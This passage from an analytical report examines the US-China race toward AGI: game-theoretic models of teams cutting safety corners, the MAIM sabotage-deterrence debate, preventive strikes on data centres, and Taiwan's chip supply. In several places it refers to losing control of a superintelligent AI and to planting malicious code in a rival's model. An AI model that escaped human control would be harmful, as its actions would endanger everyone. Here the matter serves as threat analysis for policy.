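2. The team was already going to win half the time. In those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005 on average.
3. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. The race ends in disaster half the time.

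When no team knows anyone's capability, the safety level is s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and s cannot exceed 1. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
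| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, while reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. The race is also safer when winning depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a strong reason to cut corners. When each team knows only its own strength, the race is sometimes more dangerous than under full openness, as in the third row, where the teams are less hostile. Sarah Kreps argued that visible progress would calm rivals, but she was mainly concerned with the danger of war. Openness could make an attack less likely and still make AI developers more reckless.

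### When holding back is rational

Teams in that model are already racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines whether two countries would choose to race. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

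If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so accelerating alone brings a gain of 2 before costs. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

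| Shared cost (c) | Country's choice | Payoff if its rival keeps to the baseline | Payoff if its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. When c is 3, each country prefers to do what its rival does, so it should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too.

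The argument about closing windows implies that B, the payoff from coming second, is very low for an autocracy, because coming second could end the regime. If B is −10 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 5. That is more than a shared cost of 3, so the regime accelerates even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game. Until then, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI, and if one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently.

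In the earlier case where c is 1 and B is 2, both countries would accelerate if they chose only once. Suppose that each earns 1 per round if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, and that a country accelerating alone earns 1.2 while the other earns 0.3. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 per cent a round, both do better by holding back. If it is 90 per cent, both accelerate, because there will probably be no later rounds in which to punish a country for accelerating. With these numbers, they switch from holding back to accelerating at about 55 per cent.

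A government that thinks AGI is close has less reason to cooperate than one that thinks it is decades away. Punishment works only if each country can find out when the other has accelerated, and secrecy makes that difficult.

### A laggard that faces ruin either way

In the RAND model, a large enough shared cost can persuade countries to hold back. David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because his model starts when the race is already under way and each side expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner keeps the whole prize, the payoffs are:

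- to the side that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- to the side that waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a government deploys first or waits, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I. For example, if V is 6, π is 0.5, D is 10 and I is 1, deploying first is worth −3 and waiting is worth −5. A rational government therefore deploys an AI that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls the range of values of V for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 12 in this example, and from 2 to 102 if D rises to 100.

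Tan contrasts the AGI race he describes with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race, waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a worse one gives neither side more reason to wait.

The result is less robust than it looks, especially for a country that is behind. The table varies the example's assumptions one at a time.

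| Case | Value of racing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −3 | −5 | Race |
| Catastrophe ten times as costly | −48 | −50 | Race |
| The leader takes more care once the laggard drops out, so its AI is safe 80 per cent of the time | −3 | −2 | Wait |
| The laggard has a one-in-five chance of winning and pays the cost of racing anyway | −5.4 | −5 | Wait |
| The winner gives the loser 40 per cent of the prize | −4.2 | −3.8 | Wait |

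The third row matters most. Tan assumes that the winner's AI is equally likely to be safe whether or not the other side is racing, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, competition makes teams careless. A laggard therefore gains something by waiting if its withdrawal would give the leader time to be more careful. The fourth row adds a difficulty that Tan's two equal players don't have. A country that is far behind can't come first just by deciding to, and it may spend heavily and still lose.

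But in Tan's account, a government that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to race, equal to D times the difference in safety. If Chinese leaders believed that only the party could keep AI under human control, they might see racing as a duty to everyone.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the two countries as able to harm each other as well as compete. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most growth but both sides choose sabotage. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option to strike first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues found instead that repeated play can support cooperation. In Root's last model, the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread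 of dangerous systems accumulate, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

The models give different results on whether shared danger restrains a race. It does when a country can reduce the danger by holding back. A government will race if it believes that its rival will move just as fast and as carelessly either way, which is the situation Tan describes.

### The case for racing turned against itself

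*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

One danger of an American race to superintelligence is war, because rivals that understood what the technology could do would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. They might not attack if they had not grasped the danger, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race. But if they had not grasped the danger, the United States would have little reason to race them. The project would also be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres. And rivals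 would expect to win only if the race was so close that nobody had time for safety. Rivals that can steal the work may keep pace, while those that can't have more reason to attack.

If an AI did give one state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more likely and more harmful. An AI that could overpower every army could do more damage out of control than a weaker one. Its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to keep other states from catching up, which would leave little time to develop and test methods of control.

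The last danger is domestic. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman fear that this advantage would end American democracy even if the United States won the race.

An autocrat who kept personal control of superintelligence might see this last danger, the concentration of power, as one of the attractions of racing, because he might no longer need the loyalty of the army and police. Delegating control would be harder. Putting one official in charge would create a potential usurper, and dividing the project among several would slow it down.

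Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the RAND example with a shared cost of 3. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table reverses the last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, compared with two in three in the RAND example. Their confidence that imperfect verification would be enough therefore depends on how much worse they think racing is than mutual restraint.

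That judgement depends on what the leadership wants. If an ambitious regime valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2, it would race even against a rival it knew was holding back. Katzke and Futerman exclude such regimes by assuming that states care mainly about survival.

A state that cares only about survival could still race if it distrusted its rival. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. A trailing autocracy could make the same calculation, but if rushing raised its own chance of losing control to 30 per cent, it would do better to wait.

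Both sides of this debate assume that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves. States could then tolerate coming second and would have much less reason to race or to attack the leader. A government that doesn't believe in a decisive advantage will also see little reason to race for one, even if it is wrong. As the previous section showed, this may be close to Beijing's present position.

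### How a laggard races

An autocracy that did decide to race could concentrate its resources more ruthlessly than a democracy. Caplan notes that Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. A Chinese leader could order every company to hand over its chips to one project. As noted earlier, Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If the American laboratory had a fifth of its country's compute, pooling would raise the Chinese project from less than a third of that laboratory's compute to a little over half.

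But pooling would be hard to hide, and the United States could respond by pooling too. The American project would then have nine times as much compute as the Chinese one. China would also lose the benefits of competition between companies, and if the project's scientists chose a poor approach, no other Chinese laboratory would be trying a better one.

Espionage is a cheaper way to catch up. The Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite wartime secrecy. An AI model is easier to steal than a bomb factory, because a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the trained model without paying for the training. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict protection has drawbacks for the leader. Constant surveillance may put off talented researchers, and putting the whole project in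 one secure place makes it more vulnerable to a single attack.

Distillation, or training on the outputs of a rival's models, doesn't require a break-in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second mover might benefit so much from the leader's work that following is better than leading. In that case a sensible laggard would let its rival spend money on the approaches that fail. But theft and copying bring a laggard only up to what the leader has already done. That may be enough to avoid domination, but a state that wants to dominate others has to get ahead, so at some point it must find a better method or take risks that the leader won't.

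In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, taking more risks doesn't help the weaker team as much as it might hope. If there are two teams, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and scores 0.2, while a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4 and scores 0.4. The weaker team takes more risks but still loses, because the stronger team has also reduced its safety level. The weaker team could win by taking more risks only if its rival didn't do the same, perhaps because democratic regulators or voters wouldn't allow it.

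A team that is behind can make the race more dangerous even if it doesn't win. If both teams' capabilities are public and enmity (e) is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.8, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the other team copies enough of its work to cut the lead to 0.3, that chance rises to 70 per cent. A regime that steals American models to protect itself might therefore increase its risk of being destroyed by an American accident.

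The temptation to take risks would be greatest near the end of the race. Tan warns that if the side that was behind learned that its rival was about to deploy AGI, it might rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. Monitoring could keep both sides calm for years and then set off this rush by revealing that one of them was about to deploy.

### More than one finish line

Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping AI races among states, companies and researchers. Discussions of AI often wrongly assume a single race whose winner will rule everyone else. A country could be behind in building the most advanced models but ahead in putting AI to use. China has concentrated its efforts on the latter.

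To gain global control, a state that reached AGI first would still have to keep its lead until it had superintelligence, use that to build weapons that could disarm every other nuclear power, and keep control of both the AI and the people running it. Suppose an autocracy has a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, a 50 per cent chance of then keeping its lead, a 30 per cent chance of disarming its rivals after that, and a 50 per cent chance of staying in control throughout. Its chance of gaining global control would be about 2 per cent.

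An intelligence explosion might make the later steps much easier, since a sufficiently advanced AI could help with all of them. At the extreme, if winning the first race guaranteed the rest, the chance of control would equal the chance of winning that race, 30 per cent. People who speak of a single finish line are assuming something close to this extreme case, usually without defending it.

The error also makes losing look worse than it may be. A country that reaches AGI second can still copy the winner, use AI more widely, or hide and enlarge its nuclear forces. Each of these options makes second place better, and so gives the country more reason to wait. A frightened regime might therefore race hard for AGI to avoid being left behind, but once it had caught up, it might have no good reason to attempt the much harder steps that lead to global control.

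## Attacking the rival's AI programme

A government that doubts it can win the race to AGI might try to stop the leader instead, through sabotage or preventive strikes. Such attacks might preserve the existing balance of power for a time, but they would not give the attacker global control. They are also much easier to carry out than a bid for global control, which is one reason many writers on AI expect a frightened rival to try them.

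### What an attack could achieve

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller surveys possible attacks. The targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them, and the methods range from hacking to missile strikes. Mueller stresses that attacks differ in how extreme they are and in how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. Both affect the victim's response, and so the attacker's choice. The delays in the table are rough judgements, because there is no public record of a state halting a rival's AI programme.

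| Option | What it could gain | Likely delay | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Disrupts the training of a model, or makes the leader doubt a finished one | Days or weeks if the leader has clean backups, longer if it has to check everything | Fairly low, since states already hack each other |
| Covert sabotage | Puts a site or its power supply out of action without an open attack | Weeks or months for each site | Moderate, but high if people die or the attacker's role comes out |
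| Open strikes | Destroys many sites at once | Months or years, depending on how fast the leader can replace chips and buildings | Very high between nuclear powers |

Mueller points out that good defences deter an attack only if a failed attempt would hurt the attacker. An army that fails in an invasion loses soldiers and equipment, whereas a hacker who fails can try again the next day. A government that would never start a war over AI might therefore still attempt low-level sabotage, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

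Doing serious harm to a large programme is much harder. Parrack's rough rule for how compute affects research speed implies that a laboratory that lost half its compute would still work at about 70 per cent of its former speed. If replacing the chips took a year, it would lose less than four months of progress. To set it back six months, an attacker would have to keep about three-quarters of its compute out of action for the whole year. An attack in the middle of one enormous training run might do more harm than the rule suggests. Even so, damage to a few buildings would probably not stop a country with many data centres and several leading laboratories.

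If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, China would have to destroy eight-ninths of American compute to draw level, which no covert operation could do. The United States would also probably respond in kind. If each country destroyed half of the other's chips, both would slow down, but the ratio would still be nine to one.

Each new attack may also cause less delay than the last as the leader learns to protect its work. If the first attack caused a delay of six months and each later one caused half the delay of the one before, the total would never exceed a year, however many attacks followed. That could still be worth having if the attacker used the time to reach an agreement or to protect its nuclear forces.

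An attacker's willingness to halt its own AI programme is better evidence of its aims than the attack is. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But Delaney also expects that a Chinese government alarmed enough to attack would accept limits on its own programme in return for an American slowdown. A government that wanted only to deny its rival a decisive lead could accept those terms, but one that wanted global control could not, because it would need the technology for itself.

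China might have no interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Delaney thinks that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, may have more reason to attack.

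### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument that states will threaten each other's AI programmes comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the resulting form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument has five steps:

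1. A state makes a hurried bid for dominance through superintelligence.
2. If it loses control of its AI, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of its rivals.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They have the means to do so, from covert operations that degrade the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres.
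5. Each state knows that its own bid would provoke such a response, so no state dares to make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as a situation that great powers are already approaching and that governments should try to make more stable. In the more stable version they propose, the United States and China would advance slowly together, each knowing that the other could sabotage a dash for superintelligence.

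A state that relies on nuclear deterrence can wait until an attack has plainly happened before it retaliates. Under MAIM, a state threatens to ruin a rival's AI project before the project is finished, so it has to notice the danger early and act on incomplete information. Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns this difficulty.

Three responses to the proposal appeared in 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't work. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics. Delaney's later article brings together the arguments on both sides and adds some new ones.

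One objection is that there are no clear red lines, because an AI project, unlike a nuclear launch, has no single moment at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. Even the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development is blurred. The leader could therefore advance in steps too small to provoke anyone. If each new model used 20 per cent more compute than the last, no single increase would look like a reason for war, but after ten increases the models would use about six times as much.

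Defenders of MAIM reply that a threat can work without an exact trigger. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Sabotage can also start small, so that the first attacks show the leader what its rival won't tolerate.

A weakness of this reply is that a small attack works as a warning only if the leader recognises it as one, which it won't if the sabotage looks like an equipment failure. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, it loses the protection of secrecy, and the leader may feel obliged to retaliate. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests basing threats on agreed standards for safety and security. Penalties would begin with measures such as cutting off access to chips, and a coalition would threaten force only in extreme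 cases. This would make the red lines much clearer, but governments would first have to agree on the standards and find ways to check compliance.

Another objection is that the leader could hide or protect its programme by building underground or spreading the training of a model across many sites. Those who think an attack could work answer that compute is now concentrated in a small number of places, and that protecting it would take time and money, which would slow the leader down and might let China catch up. An attacker might also plant malicious code in a model, or just claim to have done so, and make the leader afraid to use the model for military purposes.

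The reply is more convincing for existing data centres than for future ones. A company cannot quickly move a large site, but it can design the next one to be harder to sabotage. As protection improved, the threat of sabotage would weaken, and a state that relied on it might decide to attack before the new sites were ready.

MAIM works best if each side leaves its programme somewhat exposed. Delaney lists measures that supporters might favour, including building data centres far from other critical infrastructure and not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let a rival watch the project and disrupt it without missiles, but it would also make the model easier to steal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite approach of making the whole AI industry resilient enough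 that attacks on it would achieve little.

The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. China may reasonably expect an attack on American soil to bring fierce retaliation, especially if the United States has publicly promised it. The data centres that train AI may also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack intended to stop one project could look like the start of a general war. Open strikes would be particularly dangerous because China built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and an American president who saw one coming could not safely assume that its warhead was conventional.

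Defenders of MAIM think that a gradual campaign would leave time to negotiate before it escalated. They add that ideas about strategy can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. But a gradual campaign is safe only if its early stages persuade the leader. If hacking delays the project by only a few weeks, the attacker may have to choose, just as the leader is about to succeed, between open strikes and giving up. One critique of MAIM, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

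### Delaney's estimate

Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that those before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). This means that the Communist Party loses control of China or that China is no longer a great power.
2. China will then attack American AI and delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
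3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying Delaney's three figures gives a chance of about 25 per cent that China attacks, the attack causes a substantial delay, and the United States backs down. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of an attack that causes a substantial delay. The remaining 17 per cent covers cases in which the United States does not back down after such an attack, and these carry the greatest danger of a major war. The table changes one of Delaney's figures at a time.

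| Case | China attacks and causes the delay | The United States then backs down | The United States does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| China's fear of losing its power: 30% instead of 70% | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| China's fear of losing its power: 90% | 54% | 32% | 22% |
| China's attack: 30% instead of 60% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| American retreat: 30% instead of 60% | 42% | 13% | 29% |
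| American retreat: 90% | 42% | 38% | 4% |

The last two rows show why the final figure of 25 per cent is a poor measure of danger. If the United States becomes less willing to retreat, the chance that MAIM "works" falls, but the chance of an attack followed by a larger conflict rises from 17 to 29 per cent. Delaney recognises that the figures would not move separately in practice. Beijing would be less likely to attack if it expected a tougher American response. If the chance of an American retreat fell to 30 per cent and the chance of a Chinese attack fell to 40 per cent as a result, the overall probability of an attack would be 28 per cent, and that of an attack without an American retreat about 20 per cent.

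Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these pressures slow AI by at least six months. But the second premise already requires a delay of that length, so on these figures the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent. If Chinese threats alone persuaded the United States not to race, China would never need to attack, and the second premise would count as false even though MAIM had succeeded.

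The evidence from Beijing bears most directly on the first premise. Delaney puts its probability as high as 70 per cent, expecting Chinese leaders to understand AI much better as its effects become obvious and their spies to follow American progress closely. But it is easier to learn what a laboratory has built than to predict how it will affect the balance of power. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If their doubts persisted until late in the race, China might recognise the danger too late to act.

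The likelihood of an attack also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved suddenly, China might have no time to respond, and if it improved slowly, China could probably keep up and would have no need to attack. Delaney expects an intermediate pace, with the decisive change taking months to years. Given Beijing's publicly known views, a 30 per cent chance that China would decide to attack now is more plausible than Delaney's 70 per cent, and would reduce the chance of an effective attack to 18 per cent. Delaney's figure could still be right for a later year.

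The third premise depends on American politics. Delaney thinks most Americans would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that the government could present a slowdown as its own decision about safety. But hawks might call any slowdown a surrender, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The United States would also have less reason to back down if it could continue its research at protected sites.

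### When the leader is the attacker

Most of this debate assumes that the trailing state attacks. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from 2025, looked at the leader's incentives as well. They developed a set of variables that affect the pressure for a preventive attack and applied it to three scenarios for military action. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the variables:

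- the expected shift in the balance of power, including its size and speed;
- how effective the available kinds of preventive action would be;
- how much they would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Leaders are under the most pressure to attack a rival's AI programme if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and think the change will be rapid and the first country's advantage will last. Slow adoption would reduce this pressure because a country that fell behind could still hope to catch up. Even a government convinced that AGI would leave it at its enemies' mercy might hold back if it expected an attack to lead to a general war that would be just as ruinous.

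The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Delaney's 42 per cent is consistent with that low probability because it covers hacking and covert sabotage as well as military action, and assumes that the United States approaches superintelligence alone.

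The finding about monopolies may seem surprising, because the trailing state has more to fear. Comparing the two situations on the four variables suggests some reasons for it.

| Variable | Trailing state trying to prevent a monopoly | Leading state trying to preserve its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Has to predict what AGI will do | Can see what its own AGI does |
| Effectiveness | Has to reach defended sites in a stronger country | Attacks a weaker programme, perhaps with AGI's help |
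| Cost | Faces retaliation from the stronger side | Faces retaliation from the weaker side, which could still be nuclear |
| Expected conflict | Fears coercion by the leader | Fears a hostile rival with AGI of its own |

The leading state, however, has less at stake than the trailing one. If its rival catches up, the leading state loses its dominance and returns to something like parity, whereas the trailing state may fear for its survival. The leading state's motive to attack should therefore be strongest if it thinks parity would be unstable, for example because the rival could overtake it. It would also have to decide quickly. If China reached AGI three to six months after the United States, Washington would have only that long to use its monopoly.

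An autocracy that built AGI first might also attack other countries' programmes, because preventing everyone else from getting AGI would remove one of the main obstacles to lasting dominance. But its rivals would still have their nuclear arsenals, and attacking their data centres could easily provoke a nuclear response.

American strategists have begun to discuss attacks of this kind. In an August 2026 study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. If China makes a surprise breakthrough, Stokes thinks the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres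 that train and run the system, including preventive strikes before China reaches AGI.

Stokes, a former White House official, repeated the idea at an online event soon afterwards. According to the South China Morning Post, as quoted by the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Stokes acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

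The reaction was hostile. The blog introduced the news with "Look who wants to start another war!" *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents, reports that many people criticised the recommendation as reckless. AI wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the criticism was. The headline also overstates the recommendation, since Stokes recommended an exercise and asked officials to consider strikes but did not propose that the United States carry them out.

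Still, the critics have a point about how such plans look from abroad. A Chinese official who read the study would learn that a former White House official wanted Washington to prepare for attacks on China's data centres just as China began to catch up. That would weaken one of China's main reasons to wait, the hope of drawing level later. China could respond by dispersing and hiding its facilities, which would make it harder for Americans to judge its progress. It could also prepare to strike first, though from the weaker position.

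*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier RAND exercise that suggests how American officials might reason under pressure. In its Two Moonshots scenario, participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have bypassed the government's usual procedures and some of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

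### Nuclear powers and harmless-looking buildings

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. A data centre under construction is much less alarming than missiles under construction, and data centres are used mostly for ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues also think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. A leadership might therefore find that the attacks it dared to make were too weak.

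Their first reason for worry is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, which would make the danger believable but leave the least time to deal with it. The concentration of chip-making in Taiwan adds to the risk because a dispute over AI could merge with the already dangerous dispute over the island.

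Secret sabotage meant to delay an AI programme without a fight could also cause a war that nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which would make war more likely.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which describes a study of possible preventive attacks, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially powerful. But uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. The drawbacks of an open attack are much easier to foresee than its benefits. That gives a regime whose first aim is survival a reason to wait, or to limit itself to acts it can deny.

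Data centres have already become military targets. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and senior leaders. Iran's retaliation in March included bombing data centres that belonged to Amazon in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) predicts that the huge sites now under construction will become high-value targets, and that new clusters of data centres could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

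The Gulf attacks show that a government at war may treat an American company's data centres as targets, even in countries that are not its main enemy. They are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop AGI, because Iran was already under attack and was retaliating, and the sites were not in the United States. Similarly, Mueller writes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces or to force concessions. The first large attack on a leading AI programme could therefore come in a war that began for some other reason.

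## Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips

Almost every leading American AI company relies on chips from Taiwan, so a blockade or invasion of the island could slow American AI without an attack on American data centres. China's interest in Taiwan long predates concern about AGI. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, and the Communist Party counts unification as part of the "national rejuvenation" it has promised by 2049. A move against Taiwan could therefore come from fear of an American lead, from the older dispute, or from both. If the prospect of a decisive American lead can push Beijing to act early anywhere, Taiwan is the most likely place, because Beijing already has another reason to act there.

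### Who depends on Taiwan's factories

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The main producer is TSMC, a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the whole foundry market at over 78 per cent. TSMC says it gets 70 per cent of its revenue from the United States (Michigan Public, 2025).

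Switching from one American chip designer to another doesn't remove the dependence on Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, notes in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 150 suppliers in Taiwan, AMD relies on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first AI chip.

TSMC is building a second base in Phoenix, Arizona, where it plans to spend $265 billion on ten chip factories (fabs), packaging plants and a research centre. Only the first fab was producing in December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In the table, a smaller number of nanometres means a newer manufacturing process.

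| Part of the Arizona site | Product | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre chips | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Building finished, volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometre chips and better | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not yet specified | Construction began on 4 December, no production date |
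| First packaging plant | Joins processors to memory | Early construction |

The Arizona packaging plant matters because an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it in the same package. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) points out that American-made chips have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging until Arizona can do it. A halt to packaging in Taiwan could therefore leave Arizona's AI chips unfinished. TSMC hopes to have the most important packaging methods working in Arizona before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*.

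Even if TSMC completes its Arizona plan, most production would remain in Taiwan. According to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), Arizona would have about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and better once all the announced fabs are complete. The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15 per cent of the company's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

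If American customers take 70 per cent of TSMC's advanced chips, in line with their share of its revenue, Arizona plants with 30 per cent of its advanced capacity would meet about 43 per cent of their needs, and plants with 15 per cent would meet about 21 per cent. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of American demand by the end of the president's term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan has called a shift on that scale impossible. TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that production at the new plant should start in the first half of 2028.

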